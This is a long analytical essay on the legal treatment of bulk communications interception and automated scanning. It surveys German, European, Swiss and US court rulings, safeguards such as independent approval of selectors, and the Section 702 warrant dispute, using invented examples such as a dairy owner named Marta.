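The German judgment of 1999 concerned an earlier stage, when the BND captured international communications and compared them with search terms. The court held that the interference with people's rights begins at capture, because capture makes a communication available to the agency and provides the material for the comparison. Storing the communication continues the interference. The comparison is also an interference, whether a machine or a member of staff does it, and even if the BND has not yet linked the message to a name.

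The court made one exception, for calls between two German lines that the BND's equipment picked up for purely technical reasons. If the BND removed them immediately after processing the signal, without leaving a trace, there was no interference. This covers calls that the BND never wanted to search, but not messages that it captured in order to search and then deleted because nothing matched. The exception would not cover the birthday email, since the filter tested it against the list.

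An interference with privacy isn't necessarily illegal. The German Federal Constitutional Court accepted the BND's monitoring in principle, though it struck down parts of the law. It required the law to state the purposes of surveillance precisely and called for independent oversight at every stage, including the fully automated ones. The state therefore has to justify even automated scanning, though it often can.

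The American and German courts disagree about whether sorting by machine is a serious matter in its own right, but the contrast is easy to exaggerate. The American court was judging only what software may do with data the government had already collected lawfully, while the German court was also judging the collection. The European Court of Human Rights later held that the intrusion grows as a message moves through the stages.

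### A scanner that finds only contraband

A scanner that reveals nothing except contraband is the easiest case for observation theorists. The US Supreme Court approved a similar method in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), in which police had walked a drug-sniffing dog around a car during a traffic stop. The majority reasoned that the dog's alert reveals only the presence of drugs, which nobody has a right to possess. A perfect scanner for known abuse images would likewise reveal nothing about innocent people, even to the person who received its alerts.

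Justice Souter pointed out in dissent that real dogs had given false alerts between 12.5% and 60% of the time in artificial tests. After a false alert, the police open the boot and see everything else in it. Similarly, a false match by a picture scanner can put a family photograph in front of a reviewer.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as contraband. A dog trained to find cocaine can't switch to finding leaflets overnight, but a hash scanner can if its operator changes the list. The Supreme Court's reasoning is persuasive only for a scanner whose errors are very rare and whose list outsiders can check.

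### A message deleted in milliseconds

On Posner's view, Marta loses nothing when the filter deletes her birthday email. The objection about power is also weak, at least for that one message, because the agency has no power over an email it has deleted. But it can still change the list before she writes again.

In a similar case in 2008, Germany's Constitutional Court held that cameras that check number plates against a police list do not interfere with a driver's rights if the system immediately deletes a plate that doesn't match. The court reversed that position in 2018. It reasoned that the police want to check every passing car, so the check is aimed at all the drivers and interferes with their rights even when their plates don't match.

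The later view is better, although the harm to any single driver, or to Marta, is close to nothing. If each deleted message counts as a very small interference, a government must at least give a reason for scanning a whole country's mail. It would never have to if each counted as zero, because a billion of them would also add up to zero.

### A language model that reports one sentence

Suppose an agency runs a language model on two years of stored email belonging to Marta, who owns a dairy, and an analyst learns from the output that she is seriously ill and hasn't told her family. The analyst hasn't opened any of her messages, so an official count of examined messages would be zero. Yet the analyst knows more about Marta than someone who had read an email in which she ordered pumps.

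The observation argument can accommodate this if observation is measured by what a person learns instead of which messages the person opens. The *Texas Law Review* note takes roughly this approach, treating the software as a sealed box and calling for legal scrutiny whenever information leaves it. Kerr leaves searches by AI out of his analysis because it is so hard to know how such a system reached its answer. The sealed-box approach is awkward for defenders of bulk screening, because the contents of the box were harmless only because nobody could read them all, and a language model can summarize them in a sentence within seconds.

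Under the American court's 2023 test, the model's sentence presents information for human inspection, so the exemption for processing shouldn't apply. An analyst would need a reason based on facts before asking the question, and "Is there anything interesting about this woman?" would probably not meet that requirement. The statute is less clear on whether the model has retrieved the "contents" of her email when the answer includes none of her own words, but the court's concern with disclosure suggests that it has. Under the German judgment, the state would already have to justify the model's reading before the model produced a sentence.

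The sentence may also be wrong. Perhaps Marta was writing about a sick cow. To find out, the analyst has to open her emails, which intrudes on her further. An analyst who leaves them closed to respect her privacy may pass on a false report about her health.

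## What European courts require of bulk interception

European judges generally treat the automated reading of communications as an intrusion that a government has to justify, and most of their rulings concern what counts as a justification. Two courts matter here. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, including Britain and Switzerland. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg interprets the law of the EU, which neither Britain nor Switzerland belongs to.

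On 25 May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on two national bulk interception programmes. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, campaign groups and journalists challenged the law under which GCHQ had tapped cables. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, a Swedish legal foundation challenged its country's law. The court held that the European Convention on Human Rights does not forbid bulk interception. But it found that both countries had violated Article 8, the right to respect for private life and correspondence, because their safeguards against abuse were too weak.

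### Four stages and eight requirements

The court described bulk interception as a process with four stages, each more intrusive than the last. First, an agency intercepts and holds a flow of communications, perhaps discarding types of traffic it is unlikely to want. Second, it applies selectors, mostly by machine. Third, an analyst examines what the selectors picked out. Fourth, the agency keeps the material, writes reports and may share them with other governments. Marta's birthday email reached the second stage and her pump order reached the third. The email from Tomas, the trader with the false customs papers, would probably go through all four.

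The court held that Article 8 applies at every stage of bulk interception, rejecting the British government's argument that nothing meaningful happened to a message before somebody selected it for examination. It added that intercepting a message and immediately discarding it is not "a particularly significant interference". Three judges thought this understated the seriousness of the first stage, because it puts the communications of perhaps millions of people in the state's hands. They also pointed out that the court had no information about how GCHQ decided what to discard.

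Because the intrusion grows, the court asked for "end-to-end safeguards". At each stage, somebody has to assess whether the measure is necessary and whether its benefits justify the intrusion. An independent body has to authorise the operation at the start, and independent bodies have to supervise it and review it afterwards. The court listed eight matters that a country's law must define clearly and checked British law against each.

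| What the law must define | The court's finding on the British law |
|---|---|
| Grounds for bulk interception | Broad, but acceptable with good safeguards elsewhere |
| Whose communications an agency may intercept | Clear enough |
| How somebody authorises the operation | Inadequate |
| How the agency selects, examines and uses material | Inadequate on selectors, otherwise acceptable |
| Precautions when sharing material | Adequate |
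| Limits on duration and storage, and rules on deletion | Adequate, but the real storage limits should be public |
| Independent supervision | Effective |
| Independent review afterwards | Effective |

The British parliamentary committee's report had left open how long GCHQ kept material that didn't match its searches. GCHQ told the court that its address-matching system discarded unmatched content immediately, and that its complex-search system did so within a few days. But it could keep unmatched metadata for up to several months, because analysts used it to piece together threats they didn't yet know about. Automatic filters deleted much of the metadata at the start, so a record of Marta's email to her sister may not have survived. The court accepted the longer period for metadata, but it was not persuaded that collecting metadata in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content,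 and it required the same basic safeguards for both.

### Who approved the warrant and the selectors

Under the old British law, a government minister alone issued the warrants for bulk interception. The court required approval by a body independent of the government, though not necessarily a judge, so a minister's approval was not enough. Ministers issued 3,007 interception warrants of all kinds in 2016 and refused only five requests. One member of the court, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, took this as proof that ministers approved requests without real scrutiny. The figures alone don't prove this, because officials and lawyers screened applications first and may have stopped the bad ones.

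An independent body can refuse an operation that has an improper purpose or would tap far more cables than it needs. The body can do this only if it knows enough about the operation, so the court said it must be told the purpose, the bearers or routes that the agency is likely to tap, and at least the categories of selectors. The British applications described the "sorts of bearers" but did not have to mention categories of selectors. Even a well-informed body can't prevent mistaken matches, because it approves the search before the software has found anything. It would not foresee from a warrant application, for example, that a list of words for explosives would pick out an order for pumps.

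The court's other main objection was that GCHQ analysts could use strong selectors linked to identifiable people without anyone else's approval. An analyst who added one had to choose a reason from a drop-down menu and explain in writing why the search was necessary and proportionate. Inspectors could read these explanations later, and the commissioner in charge of inspections said in 2016 that he was impressed by their quality. The court now requires a second person to approve such selectors before they are used, although that person may work for the same agency.

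A colleague's check can catch a mistyped address, a weak reason, or an analyst who wants to read a former partner's email, but it is much less useful when the whole agency wants the same thing. The names of American protesters reached the NSA's watch lists through official requests, so a colleague would probably have approved them. The three judges who wanted stricter rules argued that someone who works with the analyst can't judge the request fairly, and that a judge should approve every selector linked to an identified person. They added that police wiretaps usually come before a court if the case goes to trial, whereas surveillance by an intelligence agency usually doesn't. According to the European Court of Human Rights, Britain replied that GCHQ used many thousands of selectors and sometimes had to change them rapidly. That is a good reason to allow an exception for emergencies, but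 a weaker reason for never asking a judge about a selector that stays in use for months.

The minister's certificate made these defects worse. It was supposed to limit what analysts could examine, but it used categories as broad as "material providing intelligence on terrorism". This excludes very little, because an analyst who opens an innocent person's email can usually say it might have contained such intelligence.

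Britain's checks during and after surveillance were better. In 2016 inspectors examined 970 warrants, equal to 61% of the number in force at the end of the year. They could find missing records and poor explanations, but they worked from samples. Pinto de Albuquerque noted that the commissioner had failed to discover unlawful surveillance of Amnesty International and the Legal Resources Centre, a South African human rights group. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the agencies, found the surveillance after the two organisations complained.

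Anyone who suspects surveillance can go to the tribunal, which can see secret documents, cancel warrants and order an agency to destroy records. The court thought this could protect people better than a duty to notify them, because governments can often withhold notification on security grounds. The German agencies postponed most notifications, which supports that view. But Marta, unlike Amnesty, has no reason to suspect surveillance and no lawyers to pursue a complaint, so the tribunal is unlikely ever to review her case.

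Journalists get stronger protection. Before an agency uses a selector that it knows is connected to a journalist, or one that is very likely to bring up confidential journalistic material, a judge or similar independent body must decide that an overriding public interest justifies it. The agency needs the same approval to keep and examine such material if an analyst finds it by accident. Britain had no such rule, so it had also violated the right to freedom of expression. The rule works well against a deliberate search for a reporter's sources, but less well when software ranks a reporter as a suspect, because the agency may not learn the person's profession until an analyst has investigated them.

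### Sweden's permits from a court

Sweden already had many of the safeguards that Britain lacked. Its signals intelligence agency, the FRA, must obtain a permit from a special Foreign Intelligence Court. The application must name the bearers, the selectors or categories of selectors, and the period. A representative of the public's privacy interests attends the hearing and can see the file, which partly makes up for the absence of the people under surveillance. The FRA can grant itself a permit if waiting would cause serious problems, but the court must then review it without delay.

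Swedish law also restricts the search itself. It allows interception for only eight purposes, such as tracking foreign military threats and weapons proliferation, and forbids the agency to intercept messages between people who are both in Sweden. A selector that relates directly to a particular person must be of "exceptional importance" for the intelligence work. The government gave the example of an urgent need to identify the attackers after a cyberattack had caused a national crisis. This requirement is far stricter than the NSA's rules for approving targets.

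Sweden still lost, by 15 votes to 2, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021). The law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, and it did not require the FRA to consider people's privacy before sharing intelligence with foreign partners. The inspectorate that supervised the FRA also handled individual complaints, so it could be judging its own supervision. It also gave complainants no reasoned decision.

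These defects arise mostly after the search, when a court permit helps little. A judge in Stockholm can approve a narrow operation without knowing that the FRA will later send a name to a government that mistreats suspects. According to the Council of Europe's *Committee of Ministers ends its supervision of a case concerning shortcomings*, Sweden changed its law in 2024, and the committee of governments that checks compliance with the court's judgments then closed the case.

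### Whether courts should accept bulk interception at all

All seventeen judges agreed that the old British law violated the Convention. But Judge Pinto de Albuquerque rejected most of the reasoning, because he thought the court should not have accepted interception without suspicion. He would allow an agency to search a cable only for messages to or from a particular person whom it reasonably suspects of a serious offence or of activity harmful to national security. This would prohibit searches by subject, searches for messages that merely mention a suspect, and most searches for unknown people.

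His main argument was that bulk interception changes the state's relationship with everybody. Police traditionally start from a suspect, whereas an agency that scans a whole cable treats every sender as a possible suspect. He thought a society built this way would be closer to a police state than a democracy, even if codes of practice and inspectors softened the effect. He also accused the court of confusing what is useful with what is necessary. By his count, 23 European states explicitly or implicitly prohibited untargeted bulk interception and only seven practised it, so he saw no European consensus in its favour.

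The majority answered that terrorists, hostile states and criminals use technology that hides them from ordinary investigation, and that nobody can predict which route a message will take across the internet. Requiring suspicion makes sense in a criminal inquiry, which starts with an offence or a suspect, but less sense when agencies are trying to discover a threat. The majority relied partly on Anderson's finding that no alternative could fully replace GCHQ's bulk interception, and concluded that governments may use this method if they accept strict safeguards.

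Pinto de Albuquerque called this kind of reasoning circular, because governments say they can't require suspicion when the search is untargeted, but it is untargeted because they don't require suspicion. I don't think this objection quite succeeds, since requiring a known suspect really would prevent an agency from finding unknown ones, and the dispute is about whether finding them justifies the interception. His criticism of the evidence was stronger. The court never learned how many selectors or bearers GCHQ used, and Anderson had studied cases that GCHQ supplied. But Pinto de Albuquerque's own claim that mass surveillance had proved ineffective against terrorism relied on statements by European political and human rights bodies, and Anderson had seen secret evidence to the contrary.

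The argument for requiring suspicion is much stronger once an agency searches for one person's email address, because it can no longer say that the target is unknown. The three stricter judges proposed requiring the agency to show an objective observer that the person may be involved in a specific threat to national security, or may be in contact with somebody who is. This would protect a foreign minister's innocent secretary, whom the American rules allow the NSA to target. It might not protect Marta, because the supplier she writes to could be part of such a threat. The majority required a reason for each selector but set no minimum level of suspicion.

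Critics also object that the court assesses the safeguards as a whole, so a strong one can sometimes compensate for a weak one. The three judges wanted each minimum standard to be an absolute limit, and Pinto de Albuquerque warned that zealous secret services would exploit the flexibility. In *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021), a Verfassungsblog article on the Swedish case, Mark Klamberg agreed with those who saw the two judgments as normalising mass surveillance. The judgments did normalise it in principle, though both governments had to change their rules.

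The most obvious gap is in the rules on material from foreign agencies. Pinto de Albuquerque gave the example of one Londoner sending another a message on Twitter through an American server. An independent body must have authorised the operation if GCHQ intercepts the message as it leaves Britain, but not if the NSA intercepts it at the other end of the cable and gives GCHQ a copy. By twelve votes to five, the court accepted this arrangement because British rules covered the request and what GCHQ did with the material afterwards. Those rules can guard against careless handling in Britain, but not against an interception in America that GCHQ could never have justified at home.

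### Britain's minister and judge

By the time of the judgment, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 had replaced the law that the court ruled against. A minister still decides whether to issue a bulk interception warrant, but it takes effect only if a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, approves it. This two-step approval is called the "double lock". A warrant expires after six months unless the minister and a commissioner renew it.

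The commissioner applies the principles that British courts use to review government decisions. Pinto de Albuquerque warned that a judge who could overrule a minister only for acting unreasonably would not really be authorising anything, because a decision can be reasonable and still intrude more than necessary. The commissioners' office replied in 2018 that commissioners would not merely ask whether the minister had been reasonable, because that would not provide the independent safeguard Parliament intended. The double lock is therefore probably stronger in practice than the wording of the Act suggests, but this depends on how the commissioners understand their job.

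The Act also introduced a list of "operational purposes", the reasons for which an agency may select material for examination. The prime minister reviews the list every year, and the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament receives it every three months. In March 2022 the government told Parliament, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2022), that these purposes satisfied the Strasbourg court's requirement, though officials were reviewing them. This isn't entirely convincing if the requirement is to identify categories of selectors. The commissioner can see from a purpose such as counter-terrorism why GCHQ wants to search, but also needs to know whether it will search for known phone numbers or for words that thousands of innocent people use.

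The government accepted that it had to protect journalists better. In 2023 it amended the Act to require a judicial commissioner's approval for using search criteria that are intended, or highly likely, to find confidential journalistic material or identify a journalist's source.

### Germany's protection of foreigners abroad

In May 2020, in a case brought by Reporters Without Borders and seven individuals, the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the German state is bound by fundamental rights wherever it acts. Parliament had written the rules for the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, on the assumption that the constitution's protection of private communications did not cover foreigners in other countries. Under the ruling, the BND has to respect the privacy of a foreigner in Porto as well as that of somebody in Munich, though the level of protection can differ.

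The judges still allowed the BND to search foreign communications without suspicion. They called this an exceptional power, justified partly because the BND can't arrest people or search their homes. The rules on sharing are therefore unusually important, since police who receive the data could act on it. The BND may give personal data from these searches to other bodies only to protect especially important interests, and only if there are specific signs of a danger or a crime. Reports that only inform the federal government's policy are exempt.

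The sharing rule can stop the police from using the BND to get around the limits on ordinary wiretaps. It protects less against errors, because a mistranslation may make a message look like a specific sign of danger.

The law must also define the purposes of surveillance and divide the work into specific measures, so that the BND can't collect whatever looks interesting. Clear purposes make it harder to extend a programme against foreign threats to domestic protesters, as happened with the NSA's watch lists. But a search with a proper purpose can still use a badly chosen word. The law must also limit how long the BND keeps metadata and set special conditions for monitoring particular individuals.

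The BND creates a different danger when it searches for terms supplied by a foreign agency and automatically passes on the matches. Kurt Graulich, a former judge who investigated this for the German parliament in 2015, found thousands of NSA search terms aimed at European targets, including governments. The Constitutional Court required the BND to check both the partner's terms and the resulting matches thoroughly, and to obtain assurances about how the partner will use them. The BND can recognise a French ministry's address but may miss an unfamiliar private one, and it can't easily verify the NSA's assurances once the NSA has the data.

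The court also required protection for confidential relationships, such as those between lawyers and clients or journalists and sources, and for the most intimate parts of private life. Under these rules, the BND may have to delete a conversation about an affair or an illness and keep it out of reports, but an analyst usually has to read some of it first.

To enforce all this, the judges required two kinds of oversight. A court-like body must examine the main steps and be able to make binding decisions. Another body must carry out random checks of the whole process on its own initiative. Both need their own budgets and enough staff. The BND may not obstruct them by citing the "third party rule", an understanding that agencies don't pass on a partner's information without permission. Germany gave both functions to a new Independent Control Council, which began this work in 2022.

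Random checks can find mistakes that nobody complains about, including a search term that produces mostly irrelevant results. A court-like body can then order the BND to stop using the term. Neither the checks nor the court-like body can easily find plotters a filter has missed, because the BND doesn't keep their messages.

### Germany's ruling on cyber threats

The 2020 judgment covered communications between foreigners abroad. Since 2015 the G 10 Act has also let the BND search traffic between Germany and other countries for signs of international cyberattacks. In October 2024 the Constitutional Court found this power partly unconstitutional (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Strategische Inland-Ausland-Fernmeldeüberwachung durch den BND im Bereich der Cybergefahren teilweise verfassungswidrig*, 2024).

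The judges accepted that Germany had an overriding interest in detecting cyberattacks on essential infrastructure, which they said could be as dangerous as an armed attack. But the intrusion is clearly greater than the one the court approved in 1999, because people now conduct much more of their lives online and agencies can analyse much more.

The decision kept the power in force temporarily, with conditions that reveal some surprising weaknesses in the old law:

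- The BND must use automatic filters to remove purely domestic traffic, as far as technically possible, and immediately delete any that gets through. These filters are likely to have the same blind spots as the one the BND uses abroad.
- The BND may no longer use search terms that concern the most intimate parts of foreigners' private lives. The Act had banned such terms but exempted connections abroad, provided that the BND did not target Germans. The new ban stops deliberate searches of this kind, though an ordinary term can still bring up an intimate message.
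- The BND must keep its logs of the surveillance if they may be needed to notify somebody or for a court case. Under the old rule, it deleted a log from March 2025 at the end of 2026, even if the person had not yet learned of the surveillance. Logs can prove what the BND did, as long as it recorded its actions accurately.

The court also required a new law to provide independent oversight. The BND already can't begin an operation until the existing G 10 Commission agrees, and the commission's members can inspect stored data and software. But they hold an honorary office and need to meet only once a month. Under the 2020 judgment, members of a court-like body were expected to do the work as their main occupation. Part-time members can reject a bad application, but they have little time to follow what happens to the data afterwards.

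Another safeguard in the Act limits the BND to 20% of the transmission capacity on the routes it monitors. Operators rarely fill their cables, so 20% of the capacity may carry well over 20% of the traffic. The limit also does not restrict whose messages the BND searches.

The transition period ends on 31 December 2026. If no replacement is in force by then, the BND loses its power to search this traffic for cyberattacks. The case did not cover the Act's seven other purposes, such as terrorism and weapons proliferation, but they depend on many of the same supporting rules, so fixing only the cyber provision would invite another legal challenge.

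### What the EU court requires of automated analysis

The EU Court of Justice has said more than the other courts about the software itself. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it considered France's requirement that phone and internet companies let algorithms analyse their customers' metadata. The court allowed this analysis only while a country faces a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable. A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to review whether the threat exists.

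The software's criteria must be specific and reliable enough to identify people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism. They must not discriminate or rely solely on sensitive information, such as religion or political opinions. A person must re-examine each match before the authorities take any measure that harms someone. The authorities must also review the criteria regularly to keep them reliable and up to date.

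In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the court applied similar conditions to the screening of air passengers. It added that the criteria must take account of circumstances that suggest innocence as well as guilt. SKYNET would have failed this requirement because it treated Ahmad Zaidan's journeys as suspicious and had no way to include his job as evidence in his favour. The court also said that neutral-looking criteria must not put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A rule about travel to one region might do this, but agencies will find out only if they check who gets flagged.

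The court did not set a maximum error rate. It knew that most of the passengers the software matched were false positives, and accepted the system partly because officials reviewed each match. Review can clear up a mistaken name but achieves little if the reviewer approves nearly everything, so the court also required clear criteria for reviews and records that let others check them.

The 2022 judgment prohibits self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. The court reasoned that officials can't properly review a match if they don't know why the software made it, and that a person can't effectively challenge a decision nobody can explain.

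The wording of the ban on self-learning systems may not cover a classifier that learns from examples once and then stays the same. SKYNET's random forest learned its weights during training, but NSA staff could have fixed them before using it on real phones. The court's reasons for the ban still apply if nobody can explain the classifier's scores. The same problem arises with a language model that answers the same written question about every message, because a person can read the question but can't tell how the model arrived at its answer. A ban on self-learning can prevent a system from drifting unnoticed towards worse criteria, but people can still write bad criteria themselves.

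These rulings are limited because the EU's privacy rules for electronic communications apply only when a government makes companies process or hand over their customers' data. If an agency taps a cable with its own equipment and imposes no such duty on a company, national law and the human rights convention govern the tapping instead. An algorithm could therefore face strict EU conditions on a phone company's network but not on an agency's own tap.

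### Switzerland's five years to repair its law

A recent case in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, tested the Strasbourg requirements. In 2017, the digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft and several individuals, including journalists and a lawyer, asked the intelligence service to stop its radio and cable surveillance. The service refused, partly because the surveillance affected them no more than anyone else, according to the judgment of the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht). That reasoning would make surveillance harder to challenge as it covered more people. Switzerland's highest court rejected that reasoning and sent the case back for a proper examination.

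On 19 November 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the country's bulk interception of cross-border communications violated the Swiss constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. The court's *Bulk interception of cross-border communication is not compatible with fundamental rights* (2025) explains that an independent court authorised the operations in advance, and that the law was clear enough about when they could happen. But nothing guaranteed that the intelligence service would process only relevant and accurate data. The law did not protect journalists' sources or lawyers' conversations with their clients, supervision was not effective enough, and people had no adequate way to have the surveillance reviewed afterwards.

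In *Datenablage und -triage in der Kabelaufklärung* (2025), Switzerland's supervisory authority for intelligence, the AB-ND, called cable surveillance one of the most efficient technical sources of signals intelligence. It also warned that collecting so much data risks storing material that the law does not allow or that has nothing to do with the assigned task. A judge who approves an operation at the start can't remove such material from the database, so deletion rules are also needed, along with inspectors who check what the agency keeps.

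The administrative court said that these defects should in principle end the surveillance. But it allowed five years to fix them, because of the surveillance's importance and because parliament was already revising the intelligence law. If the law still falls short after that, the surveillance must stop. The parties could appeal to the Federal Supreme Court.

In *Die Funk- und Kabelaufklärung lässt sich nicht grundrechtskonform ausgestalten* (2026), Digitale Gesellschaft argues that the surveillance can't be made compatible with fundamental rights and calls for an immediate end to it. Strasbourg's case law doesn't support so broad a conclusion, since it allows bulk interception with adequate safeguards. Protecting confidential sources may still be the hardest problem to fix. Although a filter can exclude a lawyer's known phone number, it can't exclude a source who writes to a journalist for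 the first time from a new account. The agency may discover only by reading the message that it should have been excluded.

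## United States law and the dispute over warrants

The main legal dispute in the United States is about searching messages that an agency has already stored. Section 702 lets agencies collect foreigners' communications with the help of American companies, which also brings many Americans' messages into government databases. Agents can search those databases for a particular American's messages without a warrant, and Congress and the courts disagree about whether they should need one.

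### What the surveillance court approves

Suppose that Ruth, an invented dealer in Ohio, buys dairy pumps from the same Istanbul supplier as Marta. The NSA can't target Ruth under Section 702 because she is an American, but it can target the supplier and then receive a copy of whatever she and the supplier write to each other.

Government analysts, not judges, decide whether the supplier is a suitable target. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification for each subject they want to cover, such as terrorism. They attach rules for choosing targets, handling information about Americans and searching the collected messages. The court checks the rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and can approve them for up to a year. The government then orders companies to hand over the targets' communications.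 There were about 350,000 targets in 2025.

The court has often made the government amend its rules or supply more information, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Since the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024, it must normally also hear from an independent lawyer, who can argue against the government. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, credits this change with tighter limits on sharing Americans' information when agencies vet foreign travellers. But only the government can appeal, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so a mistake in the government's favour may stand for years.

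The 2024 law also extended the duty to help to service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, but exempted hotels, homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the new definition covers a "dizzying range" of businesses. The government told the oversight board that it has applied the definition narrowly, as it promised Congress. That promise does not bind a later government the way a narrower definition would.

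### Searching for an American

An FBI agent who becomes interested in Ruth can type her email address into the bureau's store of Section 702 data. Officials call this a US person query, and critics call it a backdoor search. The search can find Ruth's emails to the supplier, but not her emails to her sister unless a target was also included in the conversation.

The oversight board concluded unanimously in 2014 that the programme is a poor tool for monitoring political opponents, because the government never has all of an American's messages. This limit protects some people more than others. The database holds almost nothing from an American with no foreign contacts, but it may hold years of conversations from a journalist who covers the Middle East.

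The NSA and CIA also search Section 702 data for information about Americans, but most of the dispute concerns the FBI because it investigates crimes and can arrest people. In 2025 the FBI received unedited data from roughly 10,600 Section 702 targets, about 3% of the total. Each target had to be relevant to an open national security investigation.

### The Hasbajrami case

Police arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident of the United States, in September 2011 as he was about to fly to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government revealed only after he had gone to prison that some of its evidence came from surveillance under Section 702. The court let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again and appealed. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the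 Warrant Requirement* (2026) sets out the rulings that followed.

On appeal, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held in 2019 that the government may collect an American's emails to a foreign target without a warrant. Other appeals courts agree. Police who lawfully tap a suspect's phone don't need a new warrant for everyone who calls it, and the Second Circuit applied similar reasoning to foreigners whom the government can target without a warrant.

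The harder issue is whether searching the stored emails for Hasbajrami's name was a new event that needed its own justification. The government's supporters say it wasn't, because the government already has the messages lawfully and a query collects nothing new, a point Lawfare stresses in its criticism of the later ruling. An agent investigating the Istanbul supplier could read all the supplier's emails, including Ruth's. Searching for her address might even protect privacy, because the agent wouldn't have to open everyone else's emails.

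The Second Circuit rejected this argument, relying partly on *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court held that police who lawfully seize a phone during an arrest still generally need a warrant to search it. The Second Circuit also noted the size of the database. An agent who searches thousands of targets' messages for Ruth is investigating her rather than the supplier, perhaps without any reason to suspect her. The judges therefore held that each such search must itself be reasonable. They were less worried about the FBI searching its own files than about it searching the much larger stores that other agencies had built for foreign intelligence.

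This reasoning is a strong argument that an agent should need a reason to search for Ruth, but it doesn't settle whether the agent needs a judge's approval. The Second Circuit knew too little about the searches to answer that question, so it sent the question back to the district court.

That court, the federal trial court for eastern New York, ruled in *U.S. v. Hasbajrami* (2025) that the government presumptively needs a warrant to search Americans' messages that it collected without one. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the government could build up a store of such messages and search it at will. The government had argued that courts recognise an exception for foreign intelligence. That exception applies only if the government has a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and a warrant would very likely hinder the collection of urgent information. The court accepted that the searches served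 national security but did not apply the exception, because the FBI had made them over many months and the government couldn't explain how getting a warrant would have hindered them.

Hasbajrami still lost. The evidence remained valid because the agents had followed rules the surveillance court had approved and couldn't have known in 2011 that they needed a warrant. Some commentators think the ruling would change little in future cases, since the government could claim that a search was urgent. That depends on how closely judges examine the claim, and the district court did examine it.

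The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court disagrees with the district court, and held in 2024 that the search rules satisfied the Fourth Amendment without a warrant. The surveillance court reviews rules before agents use them, while the district court could look back at particular searches for one man. The surveillance court is therefore better placed to judge the whole programme, and the district court to judge whether a warrant would have caused delay. EFF (2023), a digital rights group, argues that the surveillance court treats these questions completely differently from ordinary federal courts.

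The case has since returned to the Second Circuit, where it was pending in March 2026. The ACLU, which supports Hasbajrami, says that the FBI searched for information about him dozens of times in 2011. If he wins on the warrant question, trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont could exclude evidence from searches that the surveillance court still permits. Agents would have a practical reason to seek warrants in cases they expect to prosecute there, but much less reason in cases that will never reach trial.

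### Speed and value

The government's best argument against requiring a warrant is that agents often search at the start of an investigation. If the FBI receives a tip that Ruth, who lives in Ohio, is buying pumps for a weapons programme, a search would quickly show whether she has been in touch with known buyers. To get a warrant, the agent would need probable cause, and the messages might be the only evidence that could supply it. ODNI says that its agencies often lack probable cause when they are still assessing a threat.

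A warrant requirement has a real drawback, which is that agents could not search on a weak tip. Police accept the same limit when they want to search a house, but a house is private property that they have not already lawfully searched, while the FBI would be ignoring messages it already has. On the other hand, the easier it is to search on a weak tip, the more innocent people agents will look up.

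Officials also cite the programme's overall value. Information from Section 702 appeared in 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025, up from 59% the year before. The CIA's director has credited it with 70% of the agency's successes against the spread of advanced weapons. These figures are good arguments for renewing Section 702, but they have little bearing on whether to require warrants, because under a warrant rule the NSA could still collect the supplier's messages and its analysts could still read them.

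Examples of searches for Americans are more relevant to the warrant dispute. In 2023 the FBI disrupted a possible attack by an American who had researched specific infrastructure sites, less than a month after first identifying him. According to the oversight board's staff, repeated searches of Section 702 data helped agents follow his plans as he moved between messaging services. It is unclear from the published account whether the agents could have obtained a warrant, or how much they would have lost by waiting for one.

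Emergencies are the easiest part of the problem to solve, because a warrant rule can exempt them. The House of Representatives rejected a warrant rule in April 2024, on a tied vote of 212 to 212, that had exceptions for emergencies and for people who consented to the search. The consent exception would help when agents are looking for the victims of a hacking campaign, but it is less useful if they don't yet know whom to ask.

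Some bills would require a warrant to read an American's messages but not to search for them. The agent could run the search, learn that Ruth had written to three known weapons buyers, and use that fact to apply to a judge for a warrant. This would address much of the government's objection about early leads. But agents could still check without a warrant whether any American was in contact with foreign targets, which can be sensitive if, for example, the American is a reporter.

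Klein (2026), a former chairman of the oversight board, argued before the Senate Judiciary Committee against requiring court orders and said the 2024 reforms were working. The strength of that second claim depends on the FBI's record and on how much of it anyone has been able to check.

### The FBI's record and its shrinking count

The FBI broke the search rules more than 278,000 times between 2020 and early 2022, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopaedia article. Agents searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, people suspected of taking part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and crime victims. In one case described by the Brennan Center, they looked up 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

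The surveillance court had already found serious problems by 2018, when it held that the FBI's procedures for searching Section 702 data violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, as the Brennan Center's *How the FBI Violated the Privacy Rights of Tens of Thousands* (2019) describes. The procedures changed, but large numbers of improper searches continued. Many happened because agents misunderstood the rules or included Section 702 data by accident, not because they were trying to spy on opponents. Even an accidental search invades an innocent person's privacy if an agent reads their messages.

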